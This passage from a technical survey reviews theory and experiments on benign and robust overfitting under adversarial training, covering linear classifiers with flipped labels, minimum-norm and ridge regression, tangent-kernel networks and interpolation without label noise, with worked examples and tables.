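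*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows that adversarial gradient descent reaches a margin equal to the attack radius in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. The paper also shows that if each round of training instead picks an arbitrary linear classifier that fits all the adversarial examples found so far, the margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. Fitting past adversarial examples perfectly therefore guarantees little robustness by itself, and the robustness comes from gradient descent's tendency to find large margins.

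If the radius exceeds the largest margin, no linear classifier fits every training example under attack. The loss then has a finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss with a penalty on ‖θ‖_q. Chen and colleagues want to study overfitting, so they assume a radius below the largest margin.

### Two classes with flipped labels

Their data consist of two classes with centres μ and −μ in d dimensions. An input with true label ỹ is

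x = ỹμ + ξ,

where the coordinates of the noise ξ are independent, have mean zero, and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A share η of the recorded labels is wrong, in the training data and the test data alike. If each label flips independently with probability η, no classifier can have an error below η on the recorded labels, with or without an attack.

Under conditions on d, μ and ε, the classifier after t steps satisfies, with high probability over the training set,

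standard error ≤ η + exp( −C₁ [ (‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖_q) / ((C₂ + ε)√d) − C₃‖μ‖₂ (log n)/(log t) ]² ),

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are unspecified constants. For the robust error, the square bracket loses a further ε if p is at most 2, and a further ε d^(1/q − 1/2) if p is above 2. The bounds apply once t is large enough for the bracket to be positive. If the bracket is large, both errors are close to η, even though the classifier has fitted every wrong label.

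### How the proof works

The proof uses the signed training examples zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, whose margins are θ·zᵢ. In high dimension these vectors are nearly orthogonal. Each has a squared length of about d, and the inner product of any two is at most of order ‖μ‖₂² + √(d log n). The theorem requires d to be at least a large multiple of n‖μ‖₂² and of n² log n, so the sum of n such inner products is much smaller than d. A gradient step on one example then changes that example's margin far more than the other margins, and the classifier can fit any pattern of labels.

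Near-orthogonality also prevents the flipped examples from dominating the gradient. Each example enters the gradient with a weight equal to its loss. If an example's margin falls behind the others, its weight increases, and its large squared length then raises its margin again. Chen and colleagues show by induction that the largest weight is never more than a constant factor times the smallest. When η is small enough, the flipped examples account for at most an eighth of the total loss throughout training.

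The calculation for this step loses a factor of d in the term that comes from the attack, in both the preprint and the 2023 supplement. The inequality ‖z‖_q ≤ ‖z‖₂ repairs the step for p up to 2. For larger p, the repair requires a smaller radius, but any radius small enough to make the robust bound useful already meets this requirement.

Training also keeps the weights θ aligned with μ. Per unit of loss, a correctly labelled example adds at least ‖μ‖₂²/2 to μ·θ, and a flipped one subtracts at most 3‖μ‖₂²/2. With seven eighths of the loss on correctly labelled examples and one eighth on flipped ones, the sum is at least ‖μ‖₂²/4, from which the attack can remove at most ε‖μ‖_q. Over the same step, the length of θ grows by at most order √d. Dividing the growth in μ·θ by the growth in ‖θ‖₂ gives a lower bound on μ·θ/‖θ‖₂ for the limiting direction. The convergence theorem of Li, Fang and colleagues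 extends this bound to finite t, which introduces the term with log t.

The rest of the argument is a tail bound. On a new input, ỹθ·x has mean μ·θ and fluctuates by about ‖θ‖₂, and the attack subtracts ε‖θ‖_q. An error requires a fluctuation larger than the remaining margin, μ·θ − ε‖θ‖_q, and the probability of that falls exponentially in the square of the ratio of this margin to ‖θ‖₂.

### A worked example

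Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 of them with flipped labels, in 100,000 dimensions. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate, and ‖μ‖₂ = 20. An attack has no effect when the weights are zero, so the first gradient step sets θ to a multiple of the sum of the zᵢ. The table gives approximate average distances from the decision boundary for the classifier after this step, for the limit of training under a Euclidean attack, and for the ideal classifier, whose weights point along μ. A distance is positive when a training example is on the side of its recorded label, or when a new input is on the side of its true label.

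| | After one step | Limit of training | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training examples | 37 | 35 | 20 |
| Flipped training examples | 19 | 35 | −20 |
| New inputs | 9.0 | 8.0 | 20 |

The distances of new inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so at the limit they lie on average about eight standard deviations from the boundary. A Euclidean attack of radius 1 reduces this to about seven, which puts only about one new input in a trillion on the wrong side. The classifier still places all ten flipped examples as far on the wrong side as the others are on the right side, using random noise in those ten inputs that new inputs do not share.

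Fitting the noisy labels is harmless only against small enough attacks. Attacks of radius 10 would make the trained classifier misclassify about 98% of new inputs, whereas the ideal classifier would still make almost no errors. Most of this gap comes from estimating μ with only 100 examples, since it is already present after one training step.

### Training time and robust overfitting

The log t term shrinks as training continues, so the upper bound on robust error falls. This does not rule out robust overfitting, because the error itself can rise while the bound falls. This happens in the example, where the robust error rises by only a trillionth. Between the first step and the limit, the flipped examples gain weight relative to the others, and new inputs move from 9.0 to 8.0 standard deviations from the boundary.

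A better reason to rule out robust overfitting is that the robust error can have risen only slightly since the best checkpoint. With independent flips, no checkpoint can have a robust error below η, so if the final error is within, say, 0.001 of η, the rise is at most 0.001.

The log t term is also unnecessary. The inequalities for μ·θ and for the length of θ hold at every step, so dividing the first by the second gives the limiting bound from the first step. The stated bound, by contrast, takes very long to become useful. With all constants equal to 1, 50 training examples, d = 1,000 and ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.3, the bracket becomes positive only after about six million steps.

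A model can therefore fit wrong labels under attack, train indefinitely and lose almost no robustness. In regression, by contrast, Hao and Zhang show that fitting the noise makes the error under attack grow without bound.

### Conditions on the signal and the attack

If the signal strength ‖μ‖₂ grows like d^r while n and the Euclidean radius stay fixed, the main term in the bracket, ‖μ‖₂²/√d, grows like d^(2r − 1/2), which increases with d only if r is above 1/4. The upper limit of 1/2 on r comes from the requirement that d exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖₂².

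The class centres move apart while the attack radius stays fixed, so the attack becomes smaller relative to the signal, much as it becomes smaller relative to the input in Fu and Wang's limit.

Attacks in norms with p above 2 are stronger because the same ε allows perturbations of greater Euclidean length. In the bound, the attack enters as ε multiplied by d^(1/2 − 1/p), which equals d^(1/q − 1/2). For d = 10,000, this factor is 10 at p = 4 and approaches 100 as p goes to infinity. In the worked example, a maximum-norm attack with a radius of only 0.01 moves a new input by about 2.5 standard deviations.

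Chen and colleagues conclude that for p above 2 the robust error still approaches η if ε is at most of order ‖μ‖₂/d^(1/q), which becomes ‖μ‖₂/d in the limit of the maximum norm. If μ is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate carries a signal of ‖μ‖₂/√d, so the attacker may change it by only about 1/√d of that signal. The paper's bound allows a larger radius, of order ‖μ‖₂²/d, but for r below 1/2 this is still a vanishing fraction of the signal. The theorem itself covers only finite p, because the step size it allows shrinks to zero as p goes to infinity.

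### Simulations

For their simulations, Chen and colleagues drew 50 training points and 2,000 test points with standard Gaussian noise, flipped 10% of the labels, and chose μ parallel to the all-ones vector. They trained for 1,000 iterations from small random weights and averaged the results over ten runs. The attack radius was 0.1 in the Euclidean norm or 0.01 in the maximum norm, and the dimension ranged up to about 2,500. Training error reached zero in every setting.

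For ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.3 and d^0.4, both standard and robust error fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension grew. For d^0.2, both fell and then rose. This agrees with the threshold at r = 1/4, because at r = 0.2 the main term in the bracket shrinks like d^(−0.1).

The simulations also suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. For 50 points, n² log n is about 9,800, roughly four times the largest dimension tested. At ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.4, the condition on n‖μ‖₂² would require more than 300 million dimensions even if its constant were 1. However, the simulations used weak attacks. At d = 2,500 and ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.3, the Euclidean radius was about 1% of ‖μ‖₂, and the maximum-norm radius was about 5% of the signal in each coordinate.

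In the supplement, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed hidden-layer size, using ten steps of PGD to find the perturbations. These networks also reached zero training error, and both errors followed very similar trends as the dimension grew. The theorem does not cover these networks, but the result suggests that, on such data, benign overfitting under attack does not depend on the classifier being linear.

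### CIFAR-10 and networks with many parameters

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions. For that many images, n² log n is about 27 billion, nearly nine million times the input dimension. Even with a constant of 1, 3,072 dimensions would satisfy the condition for only about 30 images. The proof also needs the training vectors to be nearly orthogonal, in a sense that 50,000 vectors in 3,072 dimensions cannot satisfy. A linear classifier on the pixels could not even fit arbitrary labels for 50,000 images.

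Large networks can fit such labels, but the theorem does not automatically extend to them. In a linear classifier, d is both the number of input coordinates and the number of weights, whereas widening a network increases only the number of weights. One could apply the theorem to a lazy network by treating its parameter gradient ∇f(x) as the input, which makes d the number of parameters. But even the 267-million-parameter network mentioned earlier would have only about a hundredth of the required 27 billion parameters.

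Even with enough parameters, the gradients of different images may not be orthogonal, because similar images produce similar gradients. The attacker also perturbs the image rather than the gradient vector, and a small change to the image can change that vector a lot. The theorem refutes the general claim that fitting wrong labels under attack must reduce robustness on new inputs, but it gives no reason to expect wide image classifiers to avoid the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in them.

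In the 2023 conference version, Chen and colleagues tested whether the shape of the data matters for real images. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to CIFAR-10, kept only the images with high probability under it, and trained ResNet-18s adversarially for 100 epochs on the filtered and the original data. Robust overfitting was much milder on the filtered images, and it almost disappeared when the task was to tell aeroplanes from cars.

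They read this as partial support for their theory, but filtering both changes the shape of the distribution and removes unusual images, which are probably the hardest to fit without memorising them. The filtered images still have 3,072 dimensions, so the near-orthogonality behind the proof cannot explain the improvement. A comparison with a filter that removes hard images without fitting a Gaussian mixture would help separate the two explanations.

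### Later extensions

Recent work on ordinary training has relaxed several of these conditions. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, studied the maximum-margin classifier without assuming Gaussian-like tails. If the noise coordinates have equal variance and bounded fourth moments, a dimension of order n² is enough for near-orthogonality. If only third moments are bounded, their result needs a dimension of about n^2.7. They also dropped the requirement in earlier proofs that the noise vectors have similar lengths.

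They also proved benign overfitting for noisy labels with strong signals, a case that earlier theory had left open. A strong signal puts a flipped example deeper inside the wrong class, where it is harder to fit, so the error bound behaves differently once the signal passes a certain strength. Euclidean adversarial training with a radius below the margin ends at the same maximum-margin classifier, so these bounds apply to its clean error too, but they do not directly bound its robust error.

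Both theorems concern classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) removes this restriction for ordinary training. A bias term acts like an extra input coordinate with the same value for every example, which makes the examples less orthogonal. When the noise is equally strong in all directions, the effect is too small to change the threshold for benign overfitting.

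For adversarial training, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) extends the positive result to two-layer networks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses an attention mechanism to weight them. In their data, one patch carries a class signal of length ‖μ‖₂ and the others contain only noise. If the attacker can move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ, their bound on robust test error is

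exp( −C d s² (1 − τ/‖μ‖₂)² ),

where d is the dimension of a patch, s is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. When τ is small compared with ‖μ‖₂, training proceeds much as it does without an attack, and the network learns to attend to the patch with the signal. At larger radii, still below ‖μ‖₂, the perturbations cancel this learning. The attention stays almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which can still be robust but needs more data or a stronger signal.

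This theorem allows the attack to be a fixed fraction of the signal, so it is less restrictive about attack size than the theorem of Chen and colleagues. It is more restrictive about dimension, because its conditions together require d to be at least of order n⁴. It shows that a transformer can reach nearly zero robust training loss and still resist attacks on new inputs. Its data contain no flipped labels, so it does not show that a transformer can do this after fitting wrong labels.

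## Regression and kernel models in which fitting noise harms robustness

Hao and Zhang prove that fitting noise can make a regression model arbitrarily easy to attack. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem that a linear classifier can fit wrong labels under attack with almost no increase in error, but Hao and Zhang's models are trained without attacks.

### Risk under attack in linear regression

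Each label is y = x·θ plus noise of variance σ², and the fitted weights are θ̂. The standard risk is the average squared difference between the prediction x·θ̂ and the noiseless value x·θ. The adversarial risk is the average of the worst-case squared error given earlier, (|x·(θ̂ − θ)| + ε‖θ̂‖)². Expanding the square gives

standard risk + ε²E‖θ̂‖² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 (standard risk + ε²E‖θ̂‖²).

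An attack therefore adds ε² times the squared length of the weights to the risk, up to a factor of two. Even the true weights θ have an adversarial risk of ε²‖θ‖², but this stays finite, and in that sense the true function is robust. If a model's standard risk goes to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit, the length of its weights must also grow without limit.

### The cost of fitting noise through weak features

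A short calculation generalises the earlier illustration with 10,000 low-variance directions. Suppose the inputs contain p weak features, each of variance λ, which carry no signal. The model uses them to fit the noise in n labels, where n is much smaller than p. Let Z be the n × p matrix of these features on the training set and ξ the vector of noise values. The rows of Z are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths of about λp, so ZZᵀ is close to λp times the identity. The shortest weight vector that reproduces the noise is

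w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ξ, with ‖w‖² = ξᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ξ ≈ nσ²/(λp).

On a new input, each weak feature again has variance λ, so w adds λ‖w‖² ≈ nσ²/p to the standard risk. An attacker who moves the input a distance ε along w adds about ε²‖w‖² ≈ ε²nσ²/(λp). The second amount is ε²/λ times the first, so the gap between standard risk and risk under attack grows as the features get weaker.

Take p = n², λ = n^(−3/2), σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1.

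| Training examples n | Weak features p | Variance λ | Squared length of w | Added standard risk | Added adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |

With 100 times as much data, the ordinary error due to noise falls by a factor of 100, but the error due to noise under attack rises by a factor of 10. The total variance of the weak features, λp, is only √n here, which grows more slowly than the number of noise values the features have to fit, so the weight vector must get longer.

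### The theorem for the minimum-norm interpolator

Hao and Zhang's theorem covers general inputs. As in the work of Bartlett and colleagues, let k* be the number of leading directions after which the effective rank r_k reaches a fixed multiple of n. Let V be the total variance of all the remaining, weak directions, and θᵢ the true weight along direction i. Their benign-overfitting condition requires four quantities to vanish as n grows:

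- k*/n, the cost of noise in the leading directions
- n/R_k*, the cost of noise in the weak directions
- Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ², the signal in the weak directions
- (V/n)² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ, the error from shrinking the signal in the leading directions

Shrinkage occurs because the interpolator uses the weak directions to fit part of the signal. With a single leading feature of variance 1, it multiplies that feature's true weight by about n/(n + V), so shrinkage is small only when V is small compared with n.

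The theorem also requires the noise variance σ² to be much larger than V/n. Under these conditions, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator converges to zero in probability, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed ε. The proof bounds the expected squared length of the weights from below by a constant times nσ²/V, as in the calculation above. If the leading variances are bounded and the leading directions carry a fixed amount of signal, the shrinkage condition implies that V/n goes to zero, so any constant positive noise variance is large enough.

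The result requires noise. Without it, the interpolator is the projection of the true weights θ onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm is never larger than that of θ. Hao and Zhang conclude that this interpolator is always robust, in the sense that its adversarial risk stays bounded, though a regularised model could still do better.

Adversarial training of the same linear model would not end at this interpolator. In the case with a million training examples, suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and the noise is Gaussian. Under attacks of radius 0.1, the interpolator has a squared training loss of about 10 per example, compared with about 1.2 for the true weights. Robust training loss penalises long weight vectors, and here the penalty far exceeds the benefit of fitting the noise. Fu and Wang's linearised network reaches the interpolator only because the attacks on it exploit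 a slope that training cannot change.

### Ridge regression and the trade-off

Ridge regression penalises the squared length of the weights, and Hao and Zhang regard it as a variant of adversarial training. With penalty ρ, the estimator is

θ̂_ρ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nρI)⁻¹y,

which becomes the minimum-norm interpolator at ρ = 0. Under further conditions, they prove that for every positive penalty

standard risk(ρ) / (‖θ‖² × standard risk(0)) + adversarial risk(ρ) / ε² → ∞.

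Either the adversarial risk or the ratio of the standard risk to the interpolator's grows without bound. Hao and Zhang summarise this as showing that no penalty keeps both risks small. That claims more than the theorem proves, because the theorem limits only how fast the standard risk can vanish.

The weak-feature example shows the difference when we add one strong feature with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and set ρ = n^(−1/4). The penalty reduces the squared length of w to about nσ²V/(V + nρ)², but it also shrinks the weight on the strong feature.

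| Training examples n | Standard risk, ρ = 0 | Standard risk, ridge | Noise term under attack, ρ = 0 | Noise term under attack, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 10⁶ | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 |

Ridge regression keeps the noise term under attack below 0.01, and its standard risk still goes to zero. That standard risk is about 33 times the interpolator's at the smaller sample size and 330 times at the larger, so the ratio grows as in the theorem. Most people would accept a standard risk of 0.001 in exchange for this much robustness.

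The extra conditions require the variances and the true weights to decay slowly across directions, and the noise not to be too large relative to the signal. Hao and Zhang point out that if either the variances or the weights decay quickly, a regression on the first few directions can be both accurate and robust. But choosing how many directions to keep requires knowing the variances, which practitioners usually don't.

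### Why the classification result differs

Hao and Zhang reconcile their theorem with that of Chen and colleagues by saying that the classification result holds when label noise is low. This is correct if "low" means low relative to V/n, but the noise need not be small in absolute terms. V can be very large in classification because only the sign of the output matters, so shrinking the signal does no harm as long as it stays larger than the noise.

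The worked example for linear classifiers had 100 training examples, ten of them with flipped labels, in 100,000 dimensions, with class centres 20 from the origin. The limiting classifier placed all training examples at the same distance from the boundary, each on the side of its recorded label. Up to scale, it is therefore the minimum-norm regression fit to labels of +1 and −1. The table changes only the variance of the input noise in each coordinate. Because 10% of labels are wrong, the best regression output for the positive class is 0.8.

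| Variance per coordinate | Total V | Average output for new positive inputs | Length of weights | Average distance of new inputs from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.029 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.42 |

At a variance of 1, the model is poor at regression. It predicts 0.23 instead of 0.8, and its squared error is about half that of a model that always predicts zero. It is an excellent classifier, since an attacker has to move an average input by 8.0 to change the predicted class. At a variance of 0.0001, the regression predictions are nearly perfect, but an attack of radius 0.5 changes the predicted class of almost every new input.

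Classification alone therefore doesn't protect against the harm that Hao and Zhang describe. A large total variance in the weak directions protects the classifier, because it lets weights with a small norm absorb the noise. Regression can't use this protection, because that much variance in those directions would shrink its predictions towards zero.

The two theorems have opposite conditions. For two classes with centres μ and −μ, Hao and Zhang's shrinkage condition requires V to be much smaller than n‖μ‖². Chen and colleagues require the dimension, which is about equal to V when each coordinate has unit variance, to be at least a large multiple of n‖μ‖². No sequence of such problems satisfies both conditions, so the theorems do not conflict.

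### The two-layer tangent-kernel version

Hao and Zhang extend the result to a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime, with both layers trained by ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss. They replace the network with its linear approximation around random starting weights and assume that this linear model can represent the true function with weights close to the starting ones. Training then converges to the minimum-norm interpolator that uses the network's gradients as features.

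Let d be the number of input coordinates and l the total variance of the inputs. The theorem assumes that the width is much larger than d², that d is much larger than n, that l grows faster than n^(3/4), and that l² is much smaller than nV. Since V cannot exceed l, l must lie between n^(3/4) and n. The weak-feature example has a total variance of only about √n, so it illustrates the linear theorem but does not meet the conditions of this one.

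In this range, the standard risk goes to zero, and the adversarial risk is at least of order

ε²σ²nV/l².

The lower bound diverges slowly, because it is at most of order n/l and so grows more slowly than n^(1/4). In Hao and Zhang's example, with d = n² and a width of eⁿ, it grows like n^(1/5), so a tenfold increase takes 100,000 times as much data. Their upper bound on the standard risk also shrinks slowly, because it includes the term σ²n^(−1/8), which, ignoring constants, is still about 18% of the noise variance at a million examples.

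The proof shows why the network behaves like linear regression. For high-dimensional inputs of this kind, the tangent-kernel matrix on the training set is close to

XXᵀ/(2d) + 0.34 (l/d) I,

plus a constant added to every entry. The nonlinear part of the network contributes only the multiple of the identity, which acts as a built-in ridge penalty. That penalty is too small to stop the weights from growing. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* criticises the result on this point, arguing that its assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the tangent kernel to a linear model.

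### Tangent-kernel networks in a fixed dimension

The 2026 paper avoids this reduction by keeping the input dimension d fixed while n grows. It considers fully connected ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, trained without attacks. The inputs fill the cube [0, 1]^d with a density bounded above and below. The true function has Sobolev smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. Functions with finite norm under the tangent kernel have smoothness (d + 1)/2.

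If s exceeds d/2, a sufficiently wide network attains the best achievable worst-case rate, given earlier, when training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). Stopping at this point keeps the norm of the fitted function bounded, which limits how much an attacker can change the output. Ordinary training that stops in time can therefore produce a robust regression model without using adversarial examples.

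The paper also proves that the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at least of order log(nεᵈ) when the noise is Gaussian and nεᵈ goes to infinity. The argument is simpler than Hao and Zhang's. A ball of radius ε around a new input contains roughly nεᵈ training inputs, and the interpolator reproduces the noisy label of each one. The attacker moves the new input to the training input with the most extreme label. The largest of N Gaussian noise values with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N), so the squared error grows like log(nεᵈ).

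This step requires only that the model fit every label, so the same bound holds for any interpolator, even the spiked kernel mentioned earlier. The paper's introduction describes that model's risk as infinite after a finite training time, but the theorem proves only a lower bound that grows with dataset size.

Hao and Zhang's attacker moves along the weight vector, which combines small contributions from the noise in all n labels, whereas the attacker in the fixed-dimension result needs only one bad label nearby. This second mechanism matters little for images if they fill the cube, as the theorem assumes. With 3,072 colour values and a Euclidean radius of 128/255, the quantity nεᵈ would exceed 1 only for datasets of more than 10⁹⁰⁰ images.

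The bound on adversarial risk also holds at any finite time after n^(1 + 6/d). For 1,000 examples in five dimensions, a true function of smoothness 3, and all constants equal to 1, the recommended stopping time is about 43, while the proof of harm applies only after about 4 million. The theorems do not cover how robustness changes between these times. The gap arises partly because a kernel model is slow to separate training inputs that lie close together. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest inputs, and the proof applies only once the model has almost fitted the direction corresponding to that eigenvalue.

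Experiments partly fill this gap. The researchers followed the exact kernel solution over time on one-dimensional and five-dimensional synthetic data and on a medical dataset with ten variables, using attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The error fell and then rose on all three datasets. The late rise was steep in one dimension, while on the other two datasets the error levelled off at a high value. The error rose even at radius 0, where there is no attack, so these runs don't isolate a loss that affects only robustness. In another run, a network with 100,000 hidden units fitted ten noisy points in one dimension and ended with sharp peaks at the training inputs.

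### Adversarial kernel regression with a penalty

Training on attacked inputs can make a kernel model worse even when its labels contain no noise. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, studied the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δ))² + ρ‖f‖².

Here ‖f‖ is the kernel's norm, and kernel regression without a penalty gives the interpolator with the smallest norm. Zhang and Li kept the training set fixed and let the radius ε and the penalty ρ go to zero.

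For a small radius, the loss on one example is approximately

(|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖)².

Unless the function is flat at xᵢ, removing the last bit of a residual lowers this loss by an amount proportional to ε, while the penalty charges an amount proportional to ρ. When ρ is much smaller than ε, the solution therefore comes close to fitting every label. What remains is the choice among interpolators, and the limiting solution is the one that minimises

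(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² + (ρ/ε²)‖f‖².

To write it explicitly, let f̂ be the plain minimum-norm interpolator and P the projection onto functions that are zero at every training input. Let D be the operator for which the inner product of f and Df equals the average squared slope at the training inputs. The limit is then

f̂ − (PDP + (ρ/ε²)I)⁻¹PDf̂.

The paper prints a plus sign after f̂, but the minimisation and one of its own lemmas give a minus.

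The ratio ρ/ε² determines the result:

| Penalty ρ | Limiting solution |
|---|---|
| much larger than ε², much smaller than ε | the plain minimum-norm interpolator |
| of order ε² | a compromise |
| much smaller than ε² | an interpolator that is as flat as possible at every training input |

A function that is flat at each training input resists small attacks on the training set, but it has to be steeper elsewhere to fit the data. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x, with training inputs at −1 and 1. The cubic (3x − x³)/2 passes through both points and is flat at each, but its slope at 0 is 1.5 instead of 1. With many points, the fitted function resembles a staircase, with the training examples on the treads and some new inputs on the steep parts between them.

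In higher dimensions the effect can be much larger. Zhang and Li analysed a quadratic kernel model trained on the n coordinate vectors. If every label is 1 and the true function is the sum s of the coordinates, the flat interpolator is 2s − s². For n = 100, its steepest slope on the unit ball is 220, compared with 10 for the true function.

For this kernel and two nearby training points, Zhang and Li prove that adversarial training with too small a penalty gives a higher clean error and a larger maximum slope than plain kernel regression. With a penalty of order ε², adversarial training does better than plain regression on both measures. For general smooth kernels, they prove only that too small a penalty increases the maximum slope when the training set is large enough. All these results assume noiseless labels, so the damage comes from fitting the attacks too closely.

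This is closer to robust overfitting than the results on ordinary interpolators, because the training is adversarial and the harm accompanies greater robustness on the training set. But the theorems compare different penalties at the end of training, not different times in one run. They also assume that the radius shrinks while the training set stays fixed, so attacks reach only a tiny part of the space between examples. A large slope somewhere in that space does not by itself determine the robust error at a given radius.

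Zhang and Li followed adversarial training over time in one simulation. They trained on 50 noiseless points in three dimensions without a penalty, picking the worst of a set of random perturbations for each point, and averaged over 50 runs. Clean test error fell to 0.136 after 1,000 iterations and rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The largest slope at the test points rose by 24% over the same period. The reported slopes are around 0.03. A function that flat could not predict the labels as well as this one did, so the slopes can't be on the usual scale and only their relative change is informative.

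Their results on handwritten digits fit the theory less well, and they concern random noise added to the inputs instead of attacks. In the small-radius limit, an attack of radius ε has the same effect as random noise of length ε√d. According to the theory, training with noise and almost no penalty should do worse than plain regression, but when telling 2 from 7, training with noise had a test error of 0.16 at the smallest penalty, compared with 0.21 for plain regression. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems, which can arise when some directions in the kernel model are almost impossible to distinguish.

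## Robustness lost to interpolation without label noise

Hao and Zhang showed that without label noise, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator under attack stays bounded. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) found in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that regularised models can still be more robust than interpolators trained on the same correct labels.

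### Linear regression with correct labels

In their regression setting, each input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and its label is exactly x·θ*, where the true weight vector θ* has length 1. The dimension d and the number of training examples n grow together at a fixed ratio. With more dimensions than examples, the interpolator never fully recovers θ*, so even its clean error stays above zero.

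The attacker may add any perturbation δ of Euclidean length up to ε that is perpendicular to θ*. Since δ·θ* = 0, x + δ has the same correct label as x. Donhauser and colleagues call such perturbations consistent. The true weights are perfectly robust to them, so any error under attack comes from the fitted model.

Let v be the part of the fitted weights θ̂ that is perpendicular to θ*. The attacker can exploit only this part, and adds ε‖v‖ to the absolute error on every input. Averaging the squared error over new inputs gives

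robust risk = ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + 2ε√(2/π) ‖v‖ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + ε²‖v‖².

The first term is the clean risk. Donhauser and colleagues derived the limits of both lengths for ridge regression. The table gives the values of their formula for four times as many dimensions as examples and ε = 0.4.

| Model | Weight along θ* | Length of v | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
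| Ridge, penalty 1 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Ridge, penalty 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Because the training inputs span only a quarter of the dimensions, the interpolator has a larger component v orthogonal to θ* than along it. This component adds only ‖v‖² = 0.19 to the clean risk, but the largest term in the risk added by the attack is proportional to ‖v‖. A ridge penalty shortens v considerably but also loses some of the signal along θ*. Clean risk rises slightly and robust risk falls, so selecting the penalty by clean risk would lead to using no penalty.

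The same numbers imply that robustness falls at some point during training. Gradient descent from zero starts at a robust risk of 1. For this ratio and radius, its first steps lower that risk because the gain along θ* exceeds the harm from the stray weight. It then converges to the interpolator, whose robust risk is 1.02, so the risk must rise after its initial fall. Clean risk falls throughout training, and clean error on CIFAR-10 fell almost throughout. The training here involves no attack, so this is robust overfitting only by analogy.

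Regularisation also helps only modestly, and the models are poor. The interpolator in the table is less robust than a model that always predicts zero. With ten times as many dimensions as examples, the optimal penalty under the formula is infinite, which means predicting zero for every input.

Donhauser and colleagues trained these regression models without attacks because ordinary adversarial training cannot reach zero loss here and already behaves much like ridge regression, while training on consistent perturbations would reveal the direction of θ* and recover θ* exactly. The theorem also covers only one interpolator. Peng and Yang (2026) point out in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that such results leave open whether another could be more robust.

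### Adversarially trained classifiers

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues used adversarial training, because a linear classifier can fit its training set even under attack. The correct label is the sign of the input's first coordinate. The attack perturbs each input by at most ε in the maximum norm, and training minimises the logistic loss, with or without a ridge penalty.

In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and no penalty, for 500,000 steps of gradient descent. The worst-case margin on the training set kept improving, but stopping early gave much lower robust error on new inputs than training to the end. This is robust overfitting in the strict sense, and it occurred with correct labels. Clean error also rose, unlike on CIFAR-10.

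An unrestricted attack can change the correct label by moving the first coordinate across zero. At ε = 0.1 this is possible for about 8% of inputs, so ordinary adversarial training introduces some label noise even when the data has none. To rule out this noise as the cause of the loss of robustness, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that don't change the first coordinate. The robust errors were similar, and regularisation still helped.

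They attribute the effect to a change in how the logistic loss depends on the margins as the weights grow. When the weights are small, the loss is nearly linear, and lowering it mostly means raising the average margin. The ideal classifier, which uses only the first coordinate, has a large average margin of about 0.8. When the weights are large, the loss depends mainly on the smallest margin. The ideal classifier's smallest margin is tiny, because among 1,000 examples, the one closest to the boundary typically has a first coordinate of only about 0.001. Training can increase the smallest margin only by putting weight on irrelevant coordinates, which in high dimension distinguish the training examples from one another.

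The damage a maximum-norm attacker can do depends on the sum of the absolute values of these irrelevant weights, while clean error depends on their Euclidean length. Suppose a classifier in 8,000 dimensions has a weight of 1 on the first coordinate. The table compares two ways of distributing irrelevant weights with a Euclidean length of 0.45.

| Irrelevant weights | Sum of absolute values | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.1 |
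|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weights of size 0.1 | 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 7,999 weights of size 0.005 | 40 | 13% | over 99.9% |

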